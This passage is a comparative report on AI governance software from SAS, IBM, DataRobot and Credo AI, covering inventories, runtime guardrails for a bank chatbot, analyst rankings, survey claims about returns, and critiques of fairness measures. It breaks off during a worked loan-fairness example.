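# SAS and its rivals in AI governance software: comparisons and critiques

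## What AI governance software does and how SAS's products differ from its rivals

SAS Institute, an analytics company based in Cary, North Carolina, has sold software for statistics and prediction since 1976, much of it to banks, insurers, hospitals and governments. It also sells AI governance software, which organizations use to record, assess, approve and monitor the AI systems they build or buy.

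SAS, IBM, Credo AI and DataRobot sell competing products that address much the same problem. Departments, IT staff and purchasing offices in large firms try out and buy AI services in parallel, often with no shared list of what the firm uses. Harald Weiss, in *SAS*, a report for the German technology publisher heise, identified this as the main problem behind SAS's newest governance product. Part of it is shadow AI, which means tools such as ChatGPT or Claude that employees use without their organization's approval or knowledge.

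### From inventory to audit record

The software begins with an AI inventory, a central list of an organization's models, AI agents (systems that take actions through other software) and use cases, with an owner for each. The inventory comes first because every later function works from its entries. A use case is a particular business purpose, such as answering customers' questions, and may rely on several models. In IBM's product documentation, *Creating and managing AI use cases* lists an entry's contents as a description of the business problem, a risk level, supporting documents, an owner, a status and tags. A company can keep separate inventories, for instance one for its own models and one for those it buys.

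Someone then has to decide how much scrutiny the use case deserves. In IBM's product, a person picks the risk level under their company's policy, and IBM suggests "High" for a model that processes sensitive personal data. SAS describes a more structured process in which staff register a system through a set workflow and assign it a tier based on business impact and regulatory exposure. Companies can also load policy packs, which are ready-made sets of requirements, assessment questions and risk classes drawn from a law or standard. A pack saves a company from writing its own questionnaire, but employees still answer the questions, so the tier depends on what they know and are willing to admit.

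The next step is approval. IBM's use-case records have seventeen possible statuses, from draft to decommissioned, and include two approval steps. A reviewer approves the purpose before anyone builds the model, then the finished model before it goes into production. IBM advises rejecting a model that misses its performance thresholds. However, users can change the status by hand, so the status field alone probably doesn't keep any model out of production. Workflow tools and permissions enforce the approval, including segregation of duties, which prevents the person who built a model from also approving it.

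Models that predict outcomes are easier to test than chatbots. If a model predicts loan defaults, a tester can compare its predictions with what borrowers did, or run a challenger model (another model built for the same task) on the same data. A chatbot's answers have no recorded outcomes to compare them with, so vendors often use a second language model as a judge. The judge takes the question, the answer and sometimes the source documents, then scores whether the answer is relevant and whether the documents support it, though its scores can also be wrong.

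Monitoring repeats these measurements after release. The software looks for drift, a change in the data or in a model's performance, and alerts staff when a measure crosses a threshold. By then the customer has usually seen the output. Runtime enforcement acts sooner, checking or blocking an AI system's outputs or actions while the system operates. To do this, the software must sit between the customer and the model, which a system of record normally does not.

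Audit records show who approved a model, under what conditions, and which version ran when. IBM automatically fills "factsheets" with facts about each model, and its *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* likens the factsheets to nutritional labels. Inventories, assessments, approvals and audit records produce information about an AI system, while testing and monitoring measure its behaviour. Of the seven functions, only runtime enforcement directly changes what a customer receives.

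### SAS's five products

SAS spreads these functions over five products whose names and features overlap a lot. Viya is the underlying platform, where staff prepare data and build and run models. It includes smaller products such as Intelligent Decisioning, which chains models and business rules into one automatic decision.

Model Manager is the technical registry on Viya. SAS says it offers version control for models written in Python, R or SAS's own language, along with side-by-side comparison, deployment, drift monitoring, and a log of events such as a model's creation or deletion. Until mid-2026, its model card, a summary page for each model, depended on performance metrics that only some SAS tools supplied. The 2026.07 release added what SAS calls a lighter card, which can describe a model's purpose, limitations and out-of-scope uses. This is useful for a language model bought from another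 vendor, which seldom comes with the metrics the older card displayed.

Model Risk Manager (SAS also calls it SAS Model Risk Management) is for the people who check the modellers' work. Model risk management, a practice developed in banking, involves validating, documenting and monitoring models whose errors could cause losses. According to SAS's *Reduce model risk and increase business value*, the product keeps a central inventory, enforces signoffs, legal reviews and testing, and records the discussion around them. AI Governance Manager extends this to AI agents, generative AI and whole use cases. SAS aims it at heavily regulated industries, integrates it with Viya, and lets customers bring in outside systems through programming interfaces.

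AI Navigator is an exception. Customers can run it without Viya or any other SAS product, according to SAS's *Powering AI Governance* (2026), a German press release that also offers existing customers six months free. It is sold as an online service through Microsoft's marketplace. SAS announced it at its Innovate conference in April 2026, when it was in private preview (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and promised it for the third quarter. SAS (2026) announced general availability on 5 October, a few days late.

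SAS leaves the legal content to partners. *SAS tames AI chaos* (Bannier, 2026) reported that the consulting firm Protiviti and the AI governance company Asenion supply the policy packs, which contain compliance guidelines, assessment questions and risk classifications. The article also named Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, the largest university medical centre in the Netherlands, as an early tester, which is evidence of interest in the product but not yet of results.

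What AI Navigator does is narrower than some of its advertising. The German press release claims that it controls the agents and models behind a chatbot and ensures that their use meets regulatory requirements, a claim that SAS's own disclaimer about legal compliance undercuts. The feature list that SAS published before the release is more modest:

- a registry of models, agents and use cases, with owners
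- a page where employees can see which AI tools the company approves or prohibits
- alerts about missing documents and compliance gaps
- an audit trail
- a way to bring in "supporting materials from other tools and sources"

The same page also advertises support for bias detection and output evaluation, but the feature list includes no tool to measure bias or to score or block answers. AI Navigator probably stores the results of tests that other software runs. The list also includes no scanner to find unregistered tools on a company's network, so shadow AI seems to enter the inventory only when a person or another system reports it.

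Weiss reached a similar view after interviewing Kristi Boyd, a trustworthy-AI specialist at SAS, who said that any governance first requires visibility. Weiss judged that the product covers internal visibility, rules and approvals but leaves others to interpret national and industry rules. Weiss thought this was a sensible if unspectacular place to start.

### Where governance should sit

SAS has traditionally held that governance belongs in the platform where models run and should grow out of model risk management. Its paper *How Banks and Insurers Govern Traditional Models, Machine Learning, and GenAI Together* argues that nobody can trace a bank's decision from end to end if the bank governs each part of the process separately. One business process may combine a conventional model of default probability, a machine learning model that sorts customers, an AI system that recommends an action,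 and the rules and human judgment around them. Banks already have inventories, validators and approval routines for the older models, so SAS recommends extending those to the new ones.

SAS concedes that the old routines assumed static, interpretable models and validation on a schedule, whereas newer models may change often and give different answers to the same question. Models bought from outside suppliers are harder still to validate, because a bank cannot inspect the training data of a language model it rents, and the supplier may replace the model on its own timetable. The bank can still test the model's outputs, but that is only part of validation.

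DataRobot, a US company known for automating the building of machine learning models, takes a similar approach for the models it builds or hosts. It ties approvals, documentation and monitoring to each model's deployment. Because the software runs the model, it can measure it directly without asking anyone to fill in a form. This advantage shrinks as customers run more of their AI systems elsewhere.

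IBM joins AI governance to GRC (governance, risk and compliance) software, which tracks a company's obligations, controls and audits of every kind. IBM says its product, watsonx.governance, combines three older ones: Watson OpenScale for monitoring, AI Factsheets for records, and the model risk features of OpenPages, IBM's GRC suite. The reasoning is that officers who already track business risks such as IT failures and supplier problems should see a faulty chatbot in the same place. According to IBM's documentation, they can use the console to link a use case to a business process and to the regulations that apply to it. Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, present this combination of governance, risk, compliance and operational oversight as IBM's distinguishing strength. IBM also covers models outside its own platform, on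 Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

The drawback of IBM's watsonx.governance is its complexity. Its functions vary depending on where the customer installs it, and on IBM Cloud the console requires a connection to OpenPages, according to IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance*. Reggie Townsend, SAS's vice president for AI ethics, seems to have had suites like this in mind when he warned in the April announcement of "a tool so complex that no one uses it". The same complaint could be made about SAS's own range of five products.

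Credo AI, a California company founded in 2020, sells governance software but no platform for building models. It argues that because the rules come from laws, standards and company policy rather than any one platform, a separate layer should translate them into controls and gather evidence from whatever tools the technical teams prefer. Blake (2026) reports in a news item, *AI Governance Controls Embedded by IBM, Google, Credo AI*, that the company's Insights Hub automatically maps AI use to the EU AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework from NIST, and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. This is best treated as an advertised function. A separate layer can cover AI built with any tool, but unlike DataRobot's platform, it has only the information that people and other tools report to it.

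Much of the disagreement is over which part of AI governance is hardest. Platforms have the stronger case if the main difficulty is measuring how models behave, and GRC suites or policy layers do if it is getting lawyers, buyers and engineers to agree on who is responsible for what. SAS sells a platform, but with AI Navigator, which starts from the use case and works with any vendor's models, it has in effect begun to sell the second kind of product too. The case for that kind of product looks stronger the more of its AI a company rents, at least for keeping track of that AI.

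### One chatbot, four vendors

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. The bank rents a language model from an outside supplier and lets the model draw on documents about the bank's accounts and loans when it answers (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A customer could easily type in an account number, which would then go to the supplier. The chatbot could also easily quote a mortgage rate that the bank does not offer.

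SAS (2025) published a walk-through of a nearly identical case on Viya. The bank does not have the model itself, so Model Manager stores the code that calls it. In a separate guide, SAS (2025) explains that this kind of wrapper code standardizes inputs and outputs, which makes it easier to replace one supplier's model with another's. The model card records the chatbot's aims and the requirement that customers share no private information. A catalogue holds five approved prompts (standing instructions for the model), each with a score from 1 to 5.

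Each customer message then passes through a decision flow before it reaches the model. A text classifier checks for sensitive details such as account numbers. If it finds any, a simple rule triggers a message telling the customer not to share them, and the flow never calls the language model, which also saves money. A second classifier checks for negative sentiment and, if it finds any, adds an instruction for the model to be more understanding.

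The walk-through tests the chatbot with an outside tool, DeepEval, which uses language models as judges, and SAS displays the scores on a dashboard. The chatbot did well overall but failed a question about home loans, answering that it did not know. SAS switched from the top-rated prompt to the second-rated one, which lacked a line telling the chatbot to disclaim expertise on matters unrelated to the bank, and the chatbot then answered the question. The example shows nicely how a test can lead to a fix, but it is also a little worrying, because the fix removed a restriction and SAS reported the new answer to that one question without running the full test again.

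All the checks in that example act on what the customer types, so none would catch the invented mortgage rate. Viya can apparently check a chatbot's answers as well. SAS's *The Ins and Outs of Decision Governance* (2025) describes a telecom company whose chatbot drafts replies to billing disputes. A validation step compares each draft with the customer's data and lets only verified facts into the final message, while the system logs the prompt, the response and the checks. SAS presents this as a scenario, without instructions for building it, so the bank would have to design its own check for mortgage rates and add it to the flow before Viya could stop a wrong one.

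AI Navigator would instead record who owns the chatbot, which policies apply to it and which documents are missing. In a demonstration built around a coding assistant, SAS adds Claude as an external asset, creates the use case, applies policies, completes the assessments and manages the alerts. The test results would have to come from DeepEval, Model Manager or some other tool. Judging by its published feature list, AI Navigator would not stop the chatbot from giving a customer the wrong mortgage rate.

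**IBM.** In watsonx.governance, the bank would open a use case, assign a risk level and take the chatbot through both approvals, and a factsheet would collect the chatbot's evaluation results. Of the four vendors, IBM documents its runtime controls most thoroughly, and it includes sample code. In the sequence that IBM's *Real-Time Guardrails* describes, an input check first looks for abusive language and for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. The model then drafts an answer, and an output check scores the draft for personal data, harmful content and quality. Depending on thresholds the bank sets, the software delivers the answer, delivers it and flags it for human review, or blocks it and sends a fallback message.

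The relevant check for the mortgage rate is "faithfulness", which measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer. A made-up rate should score low and trigger the fallback. But a flagged answer still reaches the customer, and a rate copied accurately from an outdated document would pass. IBM also offers a check for evasive answers, which might well have caught the "I don't know" in SAS's home-loan example.

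With the sample code, the bank's engineers have to place the checks in the chatbot's path. *Building Trustworthy, Dependable AI at Scale* (Sosa, 2026), an IBM customer bulletin from March, describes a Guardrail Manager that lets a company define such rules once and reuse them across the use cases in its inventory. It blocks or masks responses that break the rules. This links the inventory's record of a use case to the controls on it more closely than anything in AI Navigator's feature list.

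With **DataRobot**, the bank would wrap the call to the supplier in code, much as on Viya, and deploy the wrapper on DataRobot's platform, which records its versions, approvals and traffic. DataRobot's moderation settings check prompts and answers for problems such as personal data, toxic language, attempts to hijack the model and answers that the source documents don't support well. The bank can choose to report, block or replace text that fails. DataRobot can therefore stop the bad answer too, but only if it passes through DataRobot's deployment. If the website calls the supplier directly, DataRobot can collect monitoring figures but cannot intervene.

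**Credo AI** starts from the bank's obligations. Staff register the chatbot as a use case, choose the policy packs that apply, and receive a list of controls with the evidence each one requires. A test for invented answers would be one requirement, and the score would come from the engineers' own tools. Microsoft, for example, announced in 2025 that evaluation results from its Azure AI Foundry could flow into Credo AI. A reviewer can block the chatbot's launch if there is no satisfactory score. Under this design, though, another product must block individual answers once the chatbot is live.

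| Vendor | Starting point | Systems covered | Runtime enforcement | Typical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Analytics platform and model risk management; for AI Navigator, the use case | Viya: SAS, Python and R models, and outside models through wrappers. AI Navigator: any model or agent the company registers | Viya: yes, where the customer builds the check. AI Navigator: none listed | Banks, insurers and other regulated organizations |
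| IBM | GRC software | Models on IBM's and other companies' platforms | Yes: flag, mask or block | Risk and compliance departments of large companies, with their AI teams |
| DataRobot | Platform for building and hosting models | Models on its platform; monitoring only for those outside | Yes, for traffic through its deployments | Data science and engineering teams |
| Credo AI | Laws, standards and company policy | Any use case the company registers | Left to other tools | AI governance, legal and compliance teams |

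## How analyst firms rank SAS and its rivals

Gartner, a technology research firm, has counted more than 100 vendors that market AI governance functions, according to Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant*. Few buyers have time to try even ten, so many turn to analyst firms, which sell research and advice and publish charts comparing vendors. Four such firms have ranked AI governance software since mid-2025: Forrester, IDC, Chartis and Gartner. Chartis named SAS a leader in January 2026, but Gartner's first ranking of the market, published five months later, did not include SAS.

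### What a ranking measures

An analyst firm defines a market, decides which vendors qualify, and scores them on two broad measures, roughly what a vendor sells today and how well placed it is for the next few years. IDC calls these capabilities and strategies, while Gartner calls them ability to execute and completeness of vision. IDC also sizes each vendor's marker on its chart in proportion to the vendor's market share.

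Part of the score concerns the vendor as a business. Chartis, for example, plots the completeness of a product against "market potential", which covers the vendor's business model, market penetration, finances, customer satisfaction and growth strategy. This makes sense for a bank that may depend on the software for ten years, but it also means a vendor can move up the chart without improving its product.

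The scores are expert judgments. IDC's analysts work from surveys and interviews with vendors, public information and the experience of users (Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy, 2025, *IDC MarketScape*). Chartis lists evaluation forms, customer surveys, expert interviews and vendor briefings as its sources. Neither firm describes testing the products on the same chatbot and counting the bad answers each one caught.

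### The four results

Chartis advises the risk management industry, and it published its AI governance ranking as part of a wider report on governance, resilience and compliance software. It assessed 28 suppliers, as Mitchell (2026), in *Chartis names SAS a leader in AI governance solutions*, reported. IBM, Credo AI and DataRobot were among them. The profile of SAS, Chartis' *AI Governance Solutions, 2025* (2026), gives six scores for its product:

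- model management: 4.5
- workflow: 4.2
- governance: 4.0
- data management: 4.0
- visualization and dashboards: 4.0
- model coverage: 3.9

Chartis describes the top two as "best-in-class" and the other four as "advanced", so a gap of 0.2 can change the label. SAS scored highest on work it has long done for banks and lowest, by a small margin, on the range of models it covers. The profile covers SAS Viya and the company's model risk and governance products, but not AI Navigator, which SAS announced three months later.

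The profile contains no other vendor's scores, so it doesn't show that SAS beats IBM on any of the six. "Category leader" refers to a region of the chart, not first place. Monitaur, a governance vendor that focuses on insurers, claims the same title in *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader*.

Forrester's ranking dates from the third quarter of 2025 and covers 10 vendors. Collibra, a data governance company that Forrester rated a "strong performer", has listed all 19 of Forrester's criteria. Thirteen concern the current product, including its catalogue of AI assets, policy management, audits and user interface, and six concern strategy, including vision, partners and pricing. *The Forrester Wave™: AI Governance Solutions, Q3 2025*, a summary by Spotlight, a service that tracks analyst reports, lists two leaders, Credo AI and IBM. Credo AI says it received the highest possible score on 12 of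 the criteria.

IDC examined 20 vendors in December 2025 and named Microsoft, IBM, Dataiku (2025) and Databricks among the leaders. *Databricks Named a Leader in the IDC MarketScape* (Wiley, Gossain and Vargas) announced Databricks' placement. Dataiku and Databricks both sell platforms for data and AI.

Gartner's Magic Quadrant, dated 16 June 2026, covered 13 vendors. IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo were the leaders. Gartner named Credo AI a "Visionary", its label for vendors that score better on vision than on ability to execute. OneTrust, a privacy and compliance vendor, describes the chart as placing Credo AI in the lower part of that quadrant, below OneTrust, ModelOp and Airia. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a companion report published a day later, lists 13 vendors and does not include SAS or DataRobot.

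The companion report scores the same vendors on 13 capabilities and weights those capabilities differently for four purposes, so the ranking changes with the purpose. Holistic AI, the only vendor in the quadrant's "Challenger" section, came first for risk and compliance with 3.90 out of 5, ahead of the three leaders.

| Ranking | Vendors | Published criteria | Leaders | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
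| Forrester, Q3 2025 | 10 | 13 on the product, 6 on strategy | Credo AI, IBM | Unclear whether ranked |
| IDC, December 2025 | 20 | Two broad categories: capabilities and strategies | Include IBM, Microsoft, Dataiku, Databricks | Unclear whether ranked |
| Chartis, January 2026 | 28 | 6 on the product, 5 on the business | Include SAS, Monitaur | Category leader |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 13 | 13 capabilities, in the companion report | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo | Not ranked |

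It is unclear whether Forrester or IDC evaluated SAS. The public announcements and summaries of their rankings name only some of the vendors, and SAS is not among them. SAS's *Analyst Viewpoints*, a page where the company collects its analyst reports, lists the Chartis result but no AI governance ranking from the other two firms. However, the page is promotional, so SAS may have left out a poor ranking.

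Knowing whether SAS agreed to take part would not help either. Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: Data Governance Solutions, Q3 2025* reports that SAS and IBM both declined to participate fully in a separate Forrester ranking of data governance software that same quarter. In such cases, Forrester scores the vendor anyway, using public information, briefings, customer interviews and, if necessary, estimates. But Spotlight lists refusal to participate fully as one possible reason for a vendor's absence from the AI governance ranking.

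### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each firm defined the market, before it scored anyone.

Chartis defines AI governance as the area where model risk management, GRC, model operations and cybersecurity overlap, and expects it to mature as a function within GRC. Its vendor list includes consultancies and financial risk specialists, such as PwC, Wolters Kluwer and Prometeia. This definition suits SAS, which Chartis says has based its AI governance strategy on its experience in model risk management.

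IDC wants one system to manage a model's whole life, from the start of a project to decommissioning. Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy advise buyers to avoid products that only monitor models or only report on compliance. All four of the leaders named above sell platforms on which customers build or run AI, which fits SAS's traditional view that governance belongs there. IDC also set conditions for entry:

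- at least 25 customers using the platform
- at least a year on sale
- business in North America and one other region
- governance of conventional machine learning, generative AI and agents, either available or planned for 2025

A suite of products could qualify. Microsoft's entry combined four, including its security software, so spreading governance over several products, as SAS does, would not in itself have ruled SAS out. If IDC keeps the one-year rule, AI Navigator could not qualify on its own before October 2027.

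Forrester, by contrast, advised buyers to look at a vendor's origins, and said that starting with governance as the core mission was the strongest predictor of a complete product. Credo AI fits that description almost perfectly. IBM does not, but Forrester also credited companies that had built their internal governance practices into what they sell.

Forrester's entry rules also favoured vendors that its clients already knew. To qualify, a vendor needed what Forrester calls mindshare, meaning that its corporate clients often mentioned the vendor in inquiries and consulting work. This is a reasonable way to keep a list short but somewhat circular, because clients learn about vendors partly from analysts.

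Spotlight reports that OneTrust failed on mindshare and product completeness, while ModelOp failed on mindshare and market presence. Alation, another data company, released its AI governance features after the cut-off of 14 May 2025. Gartner's ranking the following June included both OneTrust and ModelOp, and put them above Credo AI, one of Forrester's two leaders, on ability to execute. Their products may have improved in the meantime, but a buyer who relied on Forrester in 2025 would have overlooked both companies.

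Of the four IDC leaders named above, only IBM is among Gartner's 13. Gartner defines AI governance platforms as tools to define, approve and enforce an organization's policies across its AI use cases, applications and agents, whichever company built them. As of November 2025, *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, a page on Gartner's customer review site, Peer Insights, listed eight mandatory features, including automated enforcement of policies at runtime. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) repeated the runtime enforcement requirement in February.

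AI Navigator went on sale 16 weeks after Gartner's report, but the available evidence doesn't support timing as the reason for SAS's absence. Gartner's public description covers features but not the thresholds for customers, revenue or release dates that may have decided which 13 vendors were included. SAS had enough on sale in January for Chartis to rate it, and DataRobot, which had been selling governance functions since at least 2023, is also missing from Gartner's report.

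Even an earlier release might not have been enough, since AI Navigator's listed features don't include runtime enforcement. Gartner also gave "honorable mentions" to vendors outside the 13, such as Trustible (2026), but it is unclear whether SAS received one.

SAS's absence, whatever the reason, does not mean that it received a low score. Gartner named SAS a leader in decision intelligence platforms in January 2026, which suggests that it takes the company seriously in a related market.

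DataRobot's history shows how much the category changed in less than three years. DataRobot (2023) announced that it was a leader in IDC's first ranking of AI governance platforms, which compared 10 companies in 10 categories. IDC praised its approach to managing AI assets as customers created, integrated and observed them. Forrester (2026) evaluated DataRobot in a ranking of AI platforms, alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and by then Gartner had left it out of AI governance altogether. Analysts increasingly treat governance as a separate product, while DataRobot sells it mainly as part of a platform, so these changes don't mean that its governance functions got worse.

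Forrester, IDC and Gartner each named IBM a leader even though they defined the market differently, so its results are harder to attribute to those definitions. The three placements together are better evidence than any one alone, but they aren't independent, because all three firms reward a large customer base in some form and probably heard much the same account from IBM.

### Are the analysts independent?

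Analyst firms do business with the vendors they rank, and vendors then use the rankings to sell software. Microsoft's marketing site hosts the IDC excerpt that features Microsoft as a leader. The excerpt ends with an invitation to contact IDC about web rights or about putting the price of the document towards an IDC service. SAS's collection of analyst reports includes a 2025 study of trust in AI that SAS published "with insights from IDC" and a 2013 Forrester study of the economic impact of a SAS marketing product. In Dataiku's press release about its IDC placement, Schubmehl, who co-wrote the ranking, commends the company's "holistic approach".

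Analysts also benefit if the category grows. Gartner forecasts rapid growth and sells advice on what to buy. Monitaur says it had "a seat at the table shaping this category" and welcomes how closely analysts' definitions match its founding vision. Vendors that help define a market may gain an advantage before the scoring starts, one that even a fair scoring method would not remove.

The firms reply that they keep research separate from sales. Chartis says it uses a consistent, objective method "regardless of business relationships". Gartner says that a separate research organization produces its findings "without input or influence from any third party", and asks readers to treat them as opinions. Forrester says it endorses no vendor and does not advise anyone to choose a product based on its ratings.

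Gartner's statement is hard to take literally, because Gartner says on the same page that more than 23,000 vendor briefings help inform its advice. Still, analysts could hardly assess this software without talking to its makers. A briefing is also not a payment, and none of the examples above shows that money changed a placement.

Some of the results count against the theory that vendors' spending bought them places in the analysts' reports. It would be odd, if so, for Gartner to include Truyo and leave out Microsoft, a vastly larger company. Forrester also scores vendors that decline to cooperate, which is evidence against the crudest version of the charge. A subtler bias would be much harder to detect if analysts think better of the vendors they talk to most, and the firms' statements do little to rule it out.

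Selective publication is easier to demonstrate. Vendors publicize only their good results, so anyone without a subscription sees mostly winners. The excerpts also vary in quality. IDC's profile of Microsoft has a section on challenges, which warns that customers may become locked in to Microsoft's products. Chartis's profile of SAS has no such section, and it asserts that Viya "ensures the ethical handling of diverse models", which none of the six scores could establish.

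Trustible's first press release about its honorable mention from Gartner overstated the result. The release, dated 17 June 2026, announced that Gartner had "recognized" the company and argued that such recognition "validates that the problem is real". The second version, Trustible (2026), issued on 22 July, replaced "recognized" with "mentioned" in the headline, added "in our view" in several places and dropped the line about validation. Trustible gave no reason for the changes. An analyst firm's quotation rules may have required them, but that is a guess.

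Customer reviews are still too few to be a good alternative to analyst rankings. Gartner Peer Insights lists 54 products in this market, but Microsoft Purview has only 11 ratings there and IBM's watsonx.governance has two.

A ranking can still help a buyer draw up a shortlist, especially if the buyer first checks its definition and entry rules. A bank that wants to extend its model risk management to AI has good reason to give weight to Chartis's ranking. A retailer that gets all its AI from outside vendors would learn more from Gartner's. Gartner warns in a companion report, quoted by Holistic AI, that "few products meet the comprehensive needs of enterprise-level AI governance leaders".

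The rankings are much less useful for judging whether the software prevents harm, because none of the published criteria measures that. The closest are Forrester's criteria for testing workflows and observability, and Gartner's for risk scoring and policy enforcement, but these assess a product's functions, not how many unfair loan decisions or invented mortgage rates those functions have stopped. Chartis does count customer satisfaction, which is an outcome, but the customers are banks rather than borrowers. Gartner scores products on how well they track the business value of AI but has no equivalent criterion for the damage AI does. To measure harm prevented, an analyst would need customers' records of AI failures from before and after they bought the software, and neither Chartis nor IDC lists such records among its sources.

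## Whether governance software reduces harm

Supporters of AI governance software begin their case with the inventory of a company's AI systems, because a company can't test, fix or switch off a system it doesn't know it uses. Suppose a supplier announces that one of its language models sometimes reveals customers' personal data. A bank with a complete inventory can look up every use case that relies on the model and phone the owners that morning, instead of writing to all its departments and hoping they answer.

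Monitoring matters because a model can get worse after a careful review. A validator who tests a loan model in January uses data on past applicants. By June, a factory closure or a new advertising campaign may have changed who applies, and the model's predictions may no longer fit them. Continuous monitoring could detect this within weeks, while the next annual review is still seven months away. Gartner makes much the same argument and adds that regulations also change, so a company has to keep demonstrating compliance. In SAS's account of its 2025 survey, IDC research director Kathy Lange argues that companies that neglect governance and continuous oversight risk bias, drift and compliance failures.

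Someone then has to act on the alert. A warning in a shared mailbox can go unread for weeks, but a named owner knows that a manager or auditor will eventually ask about it.

This is a good argument, and it is probably sufficient for AI systems that a company has forgotten about. In other cases, the inventory has to include the system, the monitor has to measure whatever is going wrong, and the owner needs the authority to stop it. The software can help with all of this but guarantees none of it, so supporters also need evidence that harm falls in practice.

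### What the surveys measured

Gartner surveyed 360 organizations in the second quarter of 2025 and found that those using an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance than those without one. Gartner's announcement doesn't include the respondents' job titles, the definition of high effectiveness or the two percentages behind the ratio. Those percentages could be 85% and 25%, or 17% and 5%.

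If Gartner counted a central inventory and audit-ready documents as signs of effectiveness, platform users would score higher almost automatically, because the platforms supply both. Well-run companies may also be more likely to buy the software. A bank with a large risk department and years of experience validating models can more easily afford a platform, and it would probably have governed its AI fairly well without one. If companies buy platforms after something has gone wrong, the bias could also run the other way. A single survey can't separate these effects from the effect of the software.

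SAS (2026) announced a more dramatic figure on 10 September, from the second edition of its *Data and AI Impact Report: The New Economics of Trust*. IDC surveyed about 2,700 decision-makers who work on data and AI initiatives in 28 countries, with a focus on banking, insurance, life sciences and the public sector. Each organization received a trustworthiness score out of 100, based on five criteria:

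- data quality and governance
- model governance and control
- explainability and fairness
- policies for responsible AI
- auditability and accountability

IDC called organizations that scored at least 80 points "leaders" and those that scored below 40 "laggards". The "15 times more likely" figure comes from comparing the 62% of leaders that reported a strong return on their AI projects with the 4% of laggards that did.

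This comparison leaves out every organization that scored between 40 and 79. Gibson (2026), in *Trustworthy practices boost companies’ ROI in AI*, calls the leaders "a comparatively small market segment". The ratio also depends heavily on the small share of laggards that reported strong returns. If that share had been 6% instead of 4%, the headline figure would have been about 10 times.

The previous year's edition of SAS's *Study*, a survey of 2,375 people, reported that leaders were 1.6 times more likely than "followers" to at least double their return. Governance is very unlikely to have become ten times more valuable in a year. SAS probably got such different figures because it compared different groups on a different outcome.

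In its German press release, SAS nevertheless presents the result as cause and effect, telling companies that investing in trustworthy AI raises their chances of a strong return by a factor of 15. The survey can't show this, because a company with clean data and skilled engineers would probably score well on the index and also earn more from its AI. The release also reports that organizations with an optimized data foundation were four times more likely to expect a strong return, which suggests that data quality accounts for some of the difference. In a survey of this kind, it seems likely that the same person described both the governance and the returns, so enthusiasm for the company's AI programme could also have raised both answers.

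The index measures practices, and none of its five criteria is the purchase of governance software, so a company could presumably reach 80 points with spreadsheets and diligent staff. The "15 times" figure has since appeared in coverage of AI Navigator, including Bannier's article, but SAS published it before that product went on general sale.

Even a perfect study of returns would provide little evidence about harm. Gibson reports that leaders made 1.85 times greater gains across 13 business outcomes, including revenue growth, cost savings and customer experience. A lender can earn a strong return from a model that refuses some good applicants if the model saves enough staff time.

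In the survey, about 97% of users reject an AI system's recommendation at least sometimes, most often because the system can't explain it. SAS treats these overrides mainly as a loss of time and productivity, but some of them presumably stop bad decisions. In South Africa, 21.1% of respondents cited unsafe or inappropriate outputs as a reason for overriding AI. This is the closest thing in the published results to a count of harm prevented, and here employees prevented it. A company that reduced overrides could improve its returns while letting more errors through.

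### Faulty measures inside the tools

Critics also argue that the tools may measure the wrong thing. The best-known version of this criticism comes from the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed AI governance tools from governments and multilateral bodies, ranging from questionnaires to working software. It found that more than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that academic researchers had found problematic. Kaye later put the number of tools at 18 in an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*), so the 38% amounts to seven tools.

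One of the three measures is an automated version of the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment practice. Under this rule, selecting people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group counts as evidence of adverse impact. Kaye pointed out that specialists dispute the rule's reliability even in hiring, and that it wasn't designed to test AI systems. She and Dixon call such uses "off-label", like prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat.

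The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction, such as how much an applicant's income contributed to a refusal. Both are widely used, but many researchers doubt that they work well for complex models. If employees reject recommendations mainly because they come without an explanation, as SAS's finding on overrides suggests, a convincing but wrong explanation might persuade them to accept a bad decision.

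Kaye also criticized an IBM algorithm called the disparate impact remover, which Singapore's government at some point included in AI Verify, the software it publishes for testing AI systems. The algorithm is part of AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, and changes data about people so that groups look more alike before a model learns from it. Kaye objected that it builds in the logic of the four-fifths rule, which comes from US hiring, and applies that logic in other countries and to other kinds of decisions. She also worried that governments adopt technology companies' methods without questioning them.

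The review is now three years old, and its headline figure of 38% sounds worse than the underlying finding because it includes guidance documents that merely mentioned SHAP as well as software that relied on it. Kaye and Dixon did not test today's commercial platforms, so their criticism of an open-source IBM toolkit doesn't establish a fault in watsonx.governance. They also did not count the people harmed by faulty measures. Kaye told Hendrix that much of the work she reviewed was thoughtful and that it was good that these tools existed.

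Still, the review gives buyers a good reason to ask which measures a product uses and what each was designed for. Kaye and Dixon found that tools often lacked what people expect of ordinary products, such as full documentation, testing requirements and a way to report problems. They warned that a poor tool can create false confidence. Such a tool could do more harm than having none, because people who think a check has passed may stop looking for problems.

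### A loan model that passes its fairness check

Suppose a bank's loan model approves 41% of applicants from Group A and 50% from Group B. Dividing 41 by 50 gives 0.82, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so the model passes.

Now suppose that half the applicants in each group are qualified, meaning that they would repay the loan. The full results, which the bank cannot see, might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
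|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 410 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified and approved | 350 | 450 |
| Qualified but refused | 150 | 50 |
| Unqualified but approved | 60 | 50 |

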